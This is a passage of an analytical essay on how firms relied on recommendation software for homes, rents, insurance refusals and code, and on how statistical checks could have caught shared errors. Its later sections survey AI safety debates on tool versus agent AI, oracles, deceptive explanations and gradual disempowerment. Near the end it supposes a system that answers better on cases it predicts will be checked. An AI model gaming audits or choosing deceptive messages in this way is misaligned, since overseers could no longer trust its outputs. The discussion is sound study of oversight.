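The evidence on security is similarly mixed. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) describes strong evidence that AI-written code can contain security flaws, but few direct comparisons with human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared the two and found fewer automated warnings about security and defects in AI-written code, at 10.04 per 1,000 lines, than in human-written code, at 13.56. Rates of high-risk warnings were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.52.

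A firm that uses AI to write more code can end up with more flaws even if each line has fewer on average. Developers in He and colleagues' study changed about 2.4 times as many lines a month in April 2026 as in early 2025. At the warning rates found for human and AI code, a team that moved entirely from human to AI code and wrote 2.4 times as much would get nearly 80% more warnings in total and more than twice as many high-risk ones. This calculation combines two unrelated studies, and warnings are not confirmed flaws.

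### No documented large loss so far

None of these studies documents a firm that suffered a large loss because it accepted many language-model suggestions, the way Zillow did with its offers for homes. The weaker Kenyan businesses lost a substantial share of their income, but they were tiny, and each had acted on only a few suggestions.

The closest example is Amazon, whose shopping site failed several times in March 2026. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reported 120,000 lost orders from an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million from another on 5 March. Amazon then required stricter reviews of critical code for 90 days.

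The extent of AI's responsibility is disputed. According to the Financial Times, as reported by Fortune (2026), an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the previous year's third quarter, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of the incidents. It said that an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

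If Amazon is right, the AI-related incident came from one bad recommendation that an engineer could have checked against a current source. If the deleted reference was right, AI contributed to several failures, which is closer to a shared error. Either way, these were sudden outages, and Amazon could see that its site was down, so they don't show small costs building up unnoticed.

A gradual loss from AI-written code would be harder to detect than Zillow's loss, which appeared in its write-downs within months. A badly organised codebase has no market price to compare with its cost, and the company may notice only that projects take longer than they used to.

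## Which checks would have shown the pattern, and when

Which check would have worked depends mostly on how soon a decision's results arrive and who loses when the decision is wrong. The table compares the cases on these points. "Missing" marks a figure that neither the firm nor the people who studied it reported.

| Case | What the software recommended, and how often | How acceptance was measured | Effect per decision | Effect in total | Who bore it | Time until results | Who noticed first |
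|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow, second half of 2021 | Offers for homes; 18,274 purchases, number of offers missing | Missing | About $22,000 written down per home | About $400 million | Zillow | 74 days from purchase to resale | Pricing analysts, according to the investors |
| RealPage | Daily rents for about 4.2 million flats; number of recommendations missing | 40–50% within 1% of the recommendation | About $25 per flat per month | About $1.26 billion a year | Tenants | Days for lettings, years for the effect on rents | Journalists, in 2022 |
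| Nine hotels | Room prices; almost 6 million daily records | Exact match in 67% of price changes | Missing | Missing in euros | The hotels | Days to months | Researchers |
| Zara | Sale prices; number missing | 61.0% in its own shops, 46.4% in franchises | Missing | Missing; using the software raised sale revenue by 5.8% in a pilot | Zara | Weeks | Missing |
| Car parts retailer | Removal of more than 4,000 products from shops | 71.24% overridden | Missing | Overrides cut profitability by 5.77% | The retailer | Missing | Researchers, through a randomised test |
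| nH Predict | Lengths of stay; number missing | Targets of 3%, then 1%, of the forecast total; actual rate missing | Missing | Missing | Patients | Days or weeks for an appeal, over a year in court | Staff, in 2021 |
| PxDx | Refusals of claims; over 300,000 in two months | Missing | About $135 saved per refusal of one nerve test | $2.4 million a year expected from that test; overall total missing | Patients | Seven months for one outside review | Cigna's staff, before adding the test |
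| Kenyan businesses | About 7,900 suggestions to 322 owners | Missing | Missing | Profits nearly 10% lower in the weaker half | The owners | About two and a half months | Researchers |
| Software company | Code changes; 196,212 pull requests, not all AI-written | 85% merged | Missing | Missing | The company, if anyone | Minutes for a crash, unknown for slow costs | Nobody has shown a loss |

The totals measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the cases. Zillow's total comes from its accounts, RealPage's from an economic model, and Cigna's from a forecast its staff made for a single test. Six of the nine rows have no figure for a single decision. Some of these figures would be hard to measure, but naviHealth must have had the forecast and actual length of each stay, since it set targets for the gap between them.

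### How many results it takes

Fortune (2022) describes a house that Zillow bought for $350,000, listed for $366,000 and sold three months later for $329,000, a loss of 6% before costs. If independent errors have a standard deviation of 7%, as in the first section's example, about one house in five would lose at least 6% even if the software had no shared error. With a shared error of 3%, about one in three would. A loss like this is slightly more likely if the software has a shared error, so this sale alone is weak evidence of one.

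The number of completed results needed to recognise a shared error is:

n = ((z₁ + z₂) × s / b)²

- n is the number of results, such as homes bought and resold.
- b is the shared error the firm wants to detect.
- s is the standard deviation of the independent error.
- z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm. It is 1.645 for a 5% risk in a one-sided test, which looks only for overpayment.
- z₂ sets the chance of catching a real error, which statisticians call power. It is 0.842 for a chance of 80%.

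With b = 3% and s = 7%, n is 33.7, so about 34 resales are enough. Smaller errors need many more resales because n grows with the square of s/b. An error of 1% would need 303.

### Results that arrive too late

Zillow bought about 105 homes a day in the third quarter of 2021, so it took roughly eight hours to buy 34. It then had to sell them, and its quarterly accounts show that it had held the homes it sold for an average of 74 days. At the same pace, it would buy another 7,800 homes in that time. If each cost $400,000 and Zillow overpaid by 3%, the excess would total $93 million before a typical home from the first 34 sold.

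The former data scientist's dates show how little time Zillow had to learn from resales. If an owner accepted an offer on 1 June, around the start of the main overlays, and closed a week later, a resale after the average interval would have come on 21 August, early enough for Zillow to learn something from it. But the overlays did not reach 7–8% until the end of July. An owner who accepted on 31 July could close on 7 August at the earliest, which puts the resale on 20 October, two days after Zillow confirmed that it would sign no more contracts that year. With a slower closing, the resale would have come after Zillow had announced the end of the business.

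The completed resales were reassuring. Homes sold in the third quarter earned an average of $9,183 before interest, or 2.4% of the sale price. That was closer to Zillow's break-even target than the result in any other quarter that year, yet the same accounts include the $304 million write-down on unsold homes. Zillow had bought many of the sold homes before the overlays reached their full size, and homes at attractive prices tend to sell first. A manager who waited for completed sales would therefore have seen the good purchases before the bad ones.

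Zillow could have learned more by grouping homes by the week it agreed to buy them and estimating what the unsold ones would sell for. Its accountants already did something similar at the end of each quarter, but the company bought 9,680 homes between the 30 June and 30 September valuations. Monthly valuations would have added two checks in that period, provided the estimates didn't come from the model that had set the offers.

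An insurer knows about a refusal on the day it makes one, so it doesn't have to wait to check for a pattern. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing home requests rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 4.1% in 2020. Detecting a rise of that size takes about 180 requests, according to a version of the formula for percentages, and the company was handling nearly 600 a day. If the rate had jumped all at once, a chart of refusals by type of care could have shown it within a day or so. The chart could not have shown whether the extra refusals were wrong, but it would have given the company a reason to check.

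### Errors that move together

The figure of 34 also treats every resale as a separate piece of evidence, although errors within one city are correlated. The effective sample size, meaning the number of unrelated results that would be equally informative, is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between the errors on any two homes. Even small correlations have a large effect:

| Correlation r | Resales needed to detect a 3% error |
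|---|---|
| 0 | 34 |
| 0.01 | about 50 |
| 0.02 | about 100 |
| 0.03 | no number is enough |

The effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, which explains the last row. This limit is 33 when the correlation r is 0.03. When r is 0.05, the limit is 20, and a firm could not reliably detect a shared error smaller than 3.9%, however many homes it sold in that market.

Resales spread across cities provide more evidence than the same number in one city. With r at 0.05, fifty resales in one city count as about 14 independent ones, while two resales in each of 25 cities count as about 48 if the cities are unrelated. Zillow was in 25 markets, which could have helped, but about half of its homes were in just three states, Florida, Texas and California, at the end of September.

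Housing markets in different cities also move together to some extent. Zillow (2021) reported that the combined markup on homes resold by the four largest iBuyers fell significantly in the third quarter from previous quarters. Zillow was one of the four, so its own offers account for part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

A firm can decide whether to keep buying before it knows if its losses come from faulty software or a falling market, because it loses the same money either way. It needs to know the cause before it decides what to repair.

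### Running totals of error

A firm that repeated the 5% test every week would get two or three false alarms a year. If it used only that week's sales, it would also ignore the earlier data. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids both problems by keeping a running total. In the worked example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the total stays near zero for seven groups of measurements and starts to climb at the eighth, where the average has shifted.

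To watch for overpayment, the firm adds each new error to a running total and subtracts an allowance, k. The firm resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and investigates if it rises above a limit, h. The allowance is half the shift the firm wants to detect, according to SAS's *XCHART Statement*. SigmaXL's software guide *CUSUM ARL* gives default settings of k = 0.5 and h = 5, measured in standard deviations.

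In an invented example, a firm averages the overpayment on each batch of five resales. The average has a standard deviation of about 3%, so a shared error of 3% is a shift of one standard deviation, which suits the default settings. In percentage points, k is 1.5 and h is 15. The software begins to overpay by 3% in batch 3.

| Batch of five resales | Average overpayment (%) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
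| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 15.5 |

No batch is alarming by itself, since the largest average is only two standard deviations from zero, and in batch 6 the firm slightly underpaid. But the total passes 15 in batch 10, after 40 overpriced homes. With these settings, the chart takes about ten batches on average to detect a shift of this size and gives a false alarm once in several hundred batches. The total was last at zero in batch 2, which suggests that the error began just afterwards, so the firm should look for something that changed then, such as a new overlay. An international standard for the method covers this kind of retrospective use as well as live monitoring, according to iTeh's *Control charts*.

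A running total doesn't shorten the delay, and it can miss some shared errors. The nine hotels' software apparently exaggerated both price increases and cuts, so its errors would roughly cancel out. The running total would show the pattern only if the hotels counted every overshoot as positive, whether the price was rising or falling. They would also need a way to judge afterwards what the best price had been, which is much harder than looking up what a house sold for.

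nH Predict is a worse case. Suppose the software forecasts 17 days for a patient who needs 27, and the insurer stops paying on day 17. If the patient then goes home, the records show a perfect forecast. The more strictly case managers kept to the forecasts, the more accurate the forecasts would appear.

### Limits, comparison groups and outside valuations

A limit on total exposure caps the loss from an error that nobody has found yet. To set the limit, the firm divides the largest total loss it would accept by the largest error per decision that all its decisions could plausibly share. If Zillow had been willing to lose $50 million, and had thought its offers might be 5% too high on $400,000 homes, or $20,000 per home, it would have stopped at 2,500 unsold homes. It held 9,790 at the end of September, and the value of its inventory had grown from $491 million to $3.76 billion in nine months.

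Such a limit was incompatible with Barton's goal of 5,000 homes a month. If Zillow held each home for 74 days, it would have had about 12,000 in stock, and every 1% of shared error would have cost nearly $50 million before the resales revealed it. Barton made a similar argument for closing the business. In Zillow's *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), he told investors that its forecasting errors made the company look like "a leveraged housing trader", and that expanding would take too much capital.

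Comparison groups help more in finding the cause of an error. A firm makes a random share of its decisions without the software, or without one part of it, much as the car parts retailer did. Zillow could have left the overlay off a random tenth of its offers. Both groups of homes would have sold in the same market, so the difference in profit would have helped separate the effect of the overlay from that of the slowdown in prices. Zillow would have needed to compare profit per offer, because fewer owners accept lower offers and the houses they sell are different. It would still have had to wait months for the results.

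Comparing two groups also takes more results, with 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × s / b)² needed in each. If rents in similar buildings typically differ by 10%, a landlord would need about 630 buildings with the software and 630 without to detect a rent increase of 1.4%, the size that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate. Even then the result could mislead, because a building without the software can charge more if its neighbours have it. To measure joint pricing, someone would have to remove the software from whole neighbourhoods, and the sample size would depend mainly on the number of neighbourhoods.

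For Zillow, independently valuing a sample of homes would probably have shown the pattern soonest. The company could have paid valuers to value randomly chosen homes without showing them the software's figure, which might have swayed them. If the valuers' own errors had a standard deviation of 5%, the combined standard deviation would be √(7² + 5²) = 8.6%, and 51 homes would be enough to detect a 3% overpayment. The valuations might have taken a couple of weeks and, at an assumed $500 each, would have cost $25,500, less than the average write-down on one home bought in the third quarter.

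However, valuers estimate what a house is worth today, while Zillow was forecasting its value months later. Zillow's managers could have defended a 7% gap between the two as expected growth, but with the valuations in hand, they would at least have had to state that forecast and justify it.

Bank of America did a rough check of more than 300 homes that Zillow had for sale. Fortune (2021) reported the results on 3 November, the day after Zillow announced the closure. In Austin, Zillow had paid prices that implied growth of 27% a year since the homes' last sale, while the city's five-year average was 6%. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a home last sold in 2020 had been through a boom that a five-year average dilutes. But the check relied on prices and listings that an outsider could obtain, so Zillow could have done a better one much earlier.

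In health insurance, the equivalent check is to have outside doctors reread a random sample of refusals. If 13% of refusals were wrong, as the inspector general found in the audit of Medicare Advantage, about 174 files would be enough to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. At five minutes a file, the reading would take less than 15 hours.

The next table applies the three checks to the main cases. Most entries are judgments about what a check would have found, because few of the firms are known to have tried one.

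| Case | Limit on the total | Random group without the software | Independent check of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow | Smaller loss, cause still unknown | Effect of the overlay, after months | High offers, within weeks |
| RealPage | Long runs of increases | Higher rents, if whole neighbourhoods take part | Little, because valuers rely on nearby rents |
| Hotels | Little | Cost of slow price changes | Little, because outsiders don't know the best price |
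| nH Predict | Unusual numbers of refusals or shortened stays | Shorter stays and any extra returns to hospital | Payments that ended too early |
| PxDx | One doctor's 121,000 refusals | Claims that doctors would have paid after reading the file | Share of refusals that were wrong |
| Kenyan businesses | Little | Harm to weaker firms, if split by earlier performance | Some offers that lose money |
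| AI-written code | Growth in changes that no person reviewed | Slower work later, after months or years | Duplicate code, if reviewers search the whole codebase |

A limit works differently for refusals than for homes. An insurer that stopped refusing claims at some number would pay for unnecessary tests, so reaching the limit should trigger a review of the earlier refusals rather than determine the next decision.

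### Why profits would not reveal higher rents

Checks of this kind usually start when a firm loses money. In the earlier example of 100 flats, a $100 rent increase raised the landlord's revenue by $3,300 a month. The 93 remaining tenants paid $9,300 more a month in total, and three households had to live somewhere else. A running total of the landlord's losses would stay at zero while this continued.

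A comparison group wouldn't help if the landlord looked only at revenue. Buildings with the software would earn more than those without it, and the landlord would reasonably conclude that the software worked. Occupancy is the figure most likely to raise doubts, but landlords who used RealPage's advisors had agreed not to judge the software by it.

Insurers have the same difficulty, because few patients appeal the refusals that save an insurer money. Detecting this kind of harm requires measuring what tenants or patients lose, and the firm has little financial reason to do that. The job therefore falls mainly to regulators, who would need data on rents together with occupancy, or on refusals by type of care.

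### What bank supervisors recommend

Banks have used models to price loans and estimate losses for decades, and their supervisors publish guidance on how to check them. The current American version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Fed and two other agencies issued in April to replace guidance from 2011. It recommends outcomes analysis, which means comparing a model's output with what later happened, and repeated monitoring as markets change. It also advises banks to assess models together as well as individually, because models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

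Some of the advice fits Zillow closely. Under the guidance, a model that has stopped performing well may need an overlay, and the guidance suggests using outcomes analysis to support such adjustments. It also calls for "effective challenge" from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. By the investors' account, Zillow's pricing analysts had the expertise but couldn't change the add-on, and the machine-learning team itself assured them it was correct.

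Landlords could follow the guidance for banks on bought-in software, which is to test a supplier's model and monitor its results even if the supplier keeps the code secret. The guidance also mentions keeping records of recommendations, responses and exceptions. Such records would make it easy to produce many of the acceptance figures missing from the first table.

The guidance has large gaps for this purpose. It defines model risk by its financial consequences, so a bank could follow it carefully while looking mainly for its own losses. It leaves out generative AI, as well as software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, which would seem to exclude a list like PxDx. The guidance is also only advice, and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the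 Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms that banks will face no criticism merely for departing from the guidance.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that covers generative AI and AI agents. It uses the term "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order, to mean AI in general. The framework suggests ranking each system by the harm it could do and how much it decides, no matter how simple the technology is. A basic program that can start payments may therefore need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts documents. By that standard, PxDx would have deserved a good deal of attention.

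According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may also look at whether a bank monitors both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, and whether the amount of human review suits the number of decisions. Neither point is binding. The November framework is more cautious than the April guidance about adding up risks, because the OCC specified that the framework does not imply that banks must do so.

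## Who was in control, the firm or its adviser

The OCC's framework suggests ranking a system partly by how much it decides. Formally, most of the programs in the earlier sections decided nothing, because someone could refuse each price or end date. naviHealth called nH Predict only a guide. In the renters' case against RealPage, the court counted in the defendants' favour that landlords had not fully delegated their pricing. Both positions depend on the assumption that people who are allowed to refuse advice control the decision.

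### Formal and real authority

Economists had studied this assumption in the relationship between bosses and their staff long before pricing software was common. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over it.

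In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone studies them, and some of the projects would be disastrous. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. The choice then goes as follows:

1. A subordinate who has learned what the projects are worth proposes their own favourite.
2. A boss who has also learned it picks the project that is best for the boss, whatever the proposal.
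3. A boss who has not learned it accepts the proposal, because choosing another project blindly could be much worse.

If the boss understands a share E of decisions and the subordinate understands a share e, the boss accepts the subordinate's proposal for lack of knowing better with probability (1 − E) × e. This is 20% if the boss understands 60% of decisions and the subordinate 50%. It rises to about 76% if the boss understands 15% and the subordinate 90%, even though the boss has the same right to refuse in both cases.

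The boss also decides how much effort to put into checking. If B is the profit from the boss's best project and α is the share of that profit the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite, an extra unit of E is worth (1 − αe) × B to the boss. That is 0.75B when α and e are both 0.5, but only 0.19B when both are 0.9. If E is proportional to this value, the share of decisions the boss understands falls from 60% to about 15%, which explains the change from the first pair of figures above to the second. The better and more trustworthy the adviser, the less the boss checks. This is sensible on average, but it lets through most of the bad proposals the adviser still makes.

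Aghion and Tirole add that bosses lose real authority when they have too many decisions to make or too little time for each. The families who ran the nine hotels had both problems, and RealPage's customers had to finish their reviews by 9:30 a.m. A Cigna doctor who signed a refusal in 1.2 seconds had almost no chance of learning enough to judge it.

In the model, a boss may gain by interfering less, because subordinates put in less effort if the boss often overrules them. That part doesn't apply to software, because a program's forecasts don't get worse when a manager rejects them. The main reason left to check less is the work that checking takes.

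### Three ways to measure influence

A boss who accepts most proposals may still be in control. Suppose the boss is informed half the time and, when informed, prefers the same project as the subordinate in 80% of cases. If the boss accepts every proposal when uninformed, the boss accepts 90 of every 100 proposals but would have chosen 40 of those 90 projects anyway.

The acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of influence. Pass-through, or how far a decision moves with the recommendation, is often better but can also mislead. A third measure is the difference between what people decided and what they would have decided without the advice. In this invented example, software recommends €200 for a hotel room on a quiet night and €220 on a busy one, and a price within 1% of the recommendation counts as accepted.

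| Manager | Prices without the software | Prices with it | Acceptance rate | Pass-through | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | €200 and €220 | €200 and €220 | 100% | 1 | €0 |
| Ben | €180 and €180 | €190 and €210 | 0% | 1 | €20 |
| Carla | €180 and €180 | €205 and €205 | 0% | 0 | €25 |

Anna knows her market and would have charged the same prices without the software. Ben always charges €10 less than the software recommends. Carla sees the recommendations, concludes that her rooms are too cheap and picks one round price for both nights. By the first two measures, Anna follows the software most closely and Carla ignores it, yet the software changed Carla's prices most and Anna's not at all.

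Anna's pass-through is 1 only because she and the software both respond to the busy night. If the hotel varied the recommendations at random, her pass-through would fall to zero. The same test would not help with Carla, because pass-through measures whether a price moves with the recommendation and does not detect a change in the general level of the price.

Only the third measure captures steering. It is also the hardest to obtain, because nobody observes the prices in the second column once the software is in use. Albright's bail study and the car parts retailer's randomised test come close to measuring it. For RealPage, the estimate of $25 per flat is a better guide to influence than the acceptance rate of 40–50%, although it depends on an economic model. For nH Predict, no published study compares patients' stays with those of similar patients whose case managers saw no forecast.

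"Without the advice" can mean without the latest recommendation or without the software at all. Comparing today's recommended rent with yesterday's shows the effect of one recommendation, but yesterday's rent may also have come from the software, so the effect of using it at all could be much larger. Neither comparison shows whether the influence was harmful, because Carla's rooms may have been too cheap.

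### Where the direction came from

If advice pushes many decisions the same way, something must have set that direction. In the cases so far, the direction came from the software's objective, the vendor's incentives or management's targets.

A program's objective is what it calculates, together with the limits on its answers. RealPage's rule let a recommended rent go above the range of competitors' rents but not below it, so the rule itself favored higher rents. Zara's software looked for the prices that would bring in the most revenue, even if clothes stayed unsold. nH Predict, by contrast, only forecast how long patients would stay.

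Vendors can steer their customers' decisions, as the hotels' supplier apparently did by exaggerating the price changes it recommended. RealPage told its staff to get new customers to switch on auto-accept.

In other cases, the firm's own management set the direction. naviHealth's target of staying within 1% of nH Predict's forecast made the forecast close to a limit. If naviHealth had kept nH Predict but dropped the target, its case managers could have asked for more days without hurting their own performance figures. Zillow's overlays raised its offers above what its models estimated.

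The employees who reviewed the recommendations often had little real authority, but they had mostly lost it to other people rather than to software. Senior managers had the most control at Zillow and naviHealth, as did the people who wrote the list of mismatched diagnoses at Cigna. RealPage's customers shared control with their supplier. Software came closest to being in control at the nine hotels, because managers there rarely had time to think about a price, though the supplier had designed the recommendations.

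None of this required the programs to have aims of their own, and they may steer firms without anyone intending it. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that an ordinary statistical mistake about how tenants respond to rents could have kept rents high.

### The case for AI that only advises

Researchers who worry about far more capable AI have long debated whether it would be safer if it only gave advice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for advice-only AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces his argument.

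Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool displays the action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. His main example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. Drivers who dislike that route can ask for another, and nothing in the program rewards it for tricking them.

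Karnofsky argued that general AI could work in the same way, and would then be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he thought people should expect the same of general AI. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone on purpose.

Most of the programs in the earlier sections are tools in this sense, and, consistent with Karnofsky's view on deception, there is no sign that any of them misled a user in pursuit of a goal of its own. But being a tool does little to prevent the harm these programs contributed to, which came from rules, targets and errors that people passed on by accepting the output.

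Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) that showing someone a plan is harder than it sounds, because a very capable tool must choose what to tell the user. If its designers score explanations by their results, a false explanation may score best. Even if they score for accuracy instead, a true but badly chosen explanation can still do harm.

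Some answers are too complex to check. The chess computer Deep Blue might recommend a pawn move, but its full reasons would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Someone who asks a program for a DNA sequence to cure a disease may have to accept the answer without being able to check it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E, the user's chance of becoming informed, would stay near zero however hard the user tried. A hotel manager, by contrast, could usually judge a recommended price better after thinking about it for an hour.

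Yudkowsky admitted he had made little progress on stating precisely what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion. Aghion and Tirole's model offers a partial answer: approval helps to the extent that the person can find out whether the suggestion is good.

### Bostrom's oracles and the pressure to automate

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the name "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions. According to *Superintelligence 15* (2014), an online reading group's summary of the chapter, an oracle could be either a tool or an agent whose only permitted action is answering. It might be useful even if its goals differed from its owner's, but the owner could also misuse it. Bostrom therefore thought the safest kind of system was less obvious than it seems.

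Bostrom treated tools separately, as systems that nobody designed to pursue goals. *Superintelligence 16*, from the same reading group, says the main worry is that a powerful enough search for solutions behaves much like a system with a goal. A program that searches a huge number of plans may find one that meets the stated criterion in a way its designers never imagined and would not want.

*Superintelligence 15* also discusses how much a preview of the plan would help. A complicated plan must be summarized, so the user will notice a fatal detail only if the AI points it out, and the AI can do that only if it has already identified the detail as one that might matter. Zillow's analysts had a simpler form of this problem, since they could see the add-on but couldn't tell whether it was too large.

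*Superintelligence 16* suggests avoiding some deception by building a tool that searches for the best plan a user could carry out, instead of the best message to send the user. The most effective plan would then rank first even if it sounded terrible, and the user could turn it down. If Garcia and colleagues are right, the hotel software put the message ahead of the plan by displaying an exaggerated room price, which was more likely than the right price to make the manager act. The exaggeration was small and probably the designer's choice, but it shows that commercial advisers already have a reason to choose messages by their effect.

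Other critics doubt that people would keep advanced AI in an advisory role. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, argues that agents will be more useful and better at learning, because they can choose which data to collect and what to try next. Human approval also slows a system down. If it takes up half of the time a trading program needs for each decision, making everything else instant can only double the program's speed, a limit that competitors can avoid by removing the approval.

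Gwern uses "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, as an example of how the human role can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players left most of the moves to programs and chose among their suggestions. From around 2007, players increasingly lost games through human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

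The business evidence supports part of this argument. By April 2026, the software company studied by He and colleagues had no human reviewer on about a third of its pull requests, after its managers had asked for twice the output. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the nine hotels would have gained by letting software set their prices. But the spare parts merchants who adjusted the software's forecasts did better than full automation, so competition favours removing people only where they cost more than they contribute.

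Gwern also points out that Google Maps affects the traffic it describes. If thousands of drivers follow it down the same side street, they create a new traffic jam. The Zestimate and RealPage's recommended rents could similarly change the market data used to make later recommendations.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool looking for the most effective plan may recommend that its owner use it more, because it is one of the owner's best resources. RealPage's long-term plan to persuade landlords to widen their auto-accept limits is similar to this, except that people at RealPage wrote it.

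Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent and proposes treating it as a comprehensive set of services. This view is closer to how firms have used AI so far, and it shifts attention from the goals a single system might have to the combined effects of many separate services.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the combined effect of many accepted recommendations could permanently deprive people of influence over the economy, culture and governments, without any AI seizing power.

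"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that social systems such as the economy and the state serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials can't ignore them entirely. If AI does most of this work, that dependence ends, and people have less money and bargaining power to steer the systems with.

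Taking advice from AI is one way people could lose control of their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. The politicians would still formally make the decisions but would lose much of their real authority. Each AI system might do exactly what its users asked while the overall result moved away from what people want. RealPage is a small example. Its software could earn every landlord more money, as intended, while tenants as a group paid more.

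Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the loss of influence by measuring, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. The example of the three hotel managers shows how hard this would be. An official count would record all six prices as set by people, while a count of accepted recommendations would record Anna's as set by the software. Neither count would show the software's effect on Carla.

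*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, finds most of the argument unconvincing unless AI systems fail to do what people want or a small group ends up with the power. It argues that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Political leaders and heads of AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reason to act on the answer. As a rough guess, the essay puts everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI at a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

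The same essay argues that transferring decisions to AI is not always a loss. People are often selfish or incompetent, and an AI that served their interests could give them more effective control over their lives. Angelova and colleagues' findings on bail judges partly support this, since 90% of the judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than it. But the benefit depends on whose interests the adviser serves. UnitedHealthcare's members would have gained little from a more capable nH Predict if naviHealth had used it to meet the same target.

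Another objection is that people fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual decline for including only feedback that makes things worse and leaving out conflict, organised resistance and changes of public opinion, any of which could slow or reverse the decline. The earlier cases contain plenty of resistance. Zillow's investors, RealPage's tenants and UnitedHealth's patients all sued, journalists exposed RealPage and Cigna, and several governments changed their rules.

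The resistance was slow, though. The federal settlement with RealPage came three years after the first major news report. The people who resisted could also turn to courts, newspapers and regulators that did not depend on the disputed software. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken those institutions at the same time as the economy, and the pricing cases can't test that prediction.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether institutions serve people as well today as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If they don't, there may be less working feedback to preserve. Health insurers, for example, could save money by refusing care long before they had software to help, and a case manager working on paper under a strict target might have sent patients home just as early.

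### How far the comparison goes

Pricing software is good evidence that the right to refuse a recommendation is not enough for control. People kept that right in nearly every case and still let through errors they could not recognise or had no time to look for. A more capable adviser would probably make this worse, because users would have more reason to trust it and its answers would be harder to check.

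The comparison is much weaker evidence about AI that might manipulate its users. None of these programs had a general model of the person using it. The hotel software, as Garcia and colleagues describe it, multiplied every price change by the same factor and did not work out what would persuade a particular manager. Language models can adapt an answer to what someone has written, but the Kenyan experiment did not test whether the assistant was steering anyone towards a goal.

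Some of the programs looked ahead, but none planned across decisions to gain influence. Zara's software considered the remaining weeks of a sale, and RealPage's spread out the dates on which leases would end. Neither chose a recommendation in order to make a manager trust it more later. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's concerns are largely about systems that could make such plans, so the absence of deception in these cases is little evidence either way about whether they are right.

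This difference also affects the checks in the previous section. Outside valuers could have found Zillow's overpayments by checking a sample of 51 homes because the software's error did not depend on whether anyone was checking. A system that could predict which of its answers people would check might give better answers in those cases than in others. A random sample would then be reliable only if the system could not predict which cases were in it.

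More capable advisers could also be easier to supervise in one respect. A rent recommendation is only a number with a few reasons, while a language model can answer questions about its advice and compare alternatives. If the answers are honest, the user becomes better informed, which raises E. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that human subordinates would benefit from giving such help if the boss's favourite project is likely to suit them too. Otherwise, they do better by withholding the information so that their own proposal goes through.
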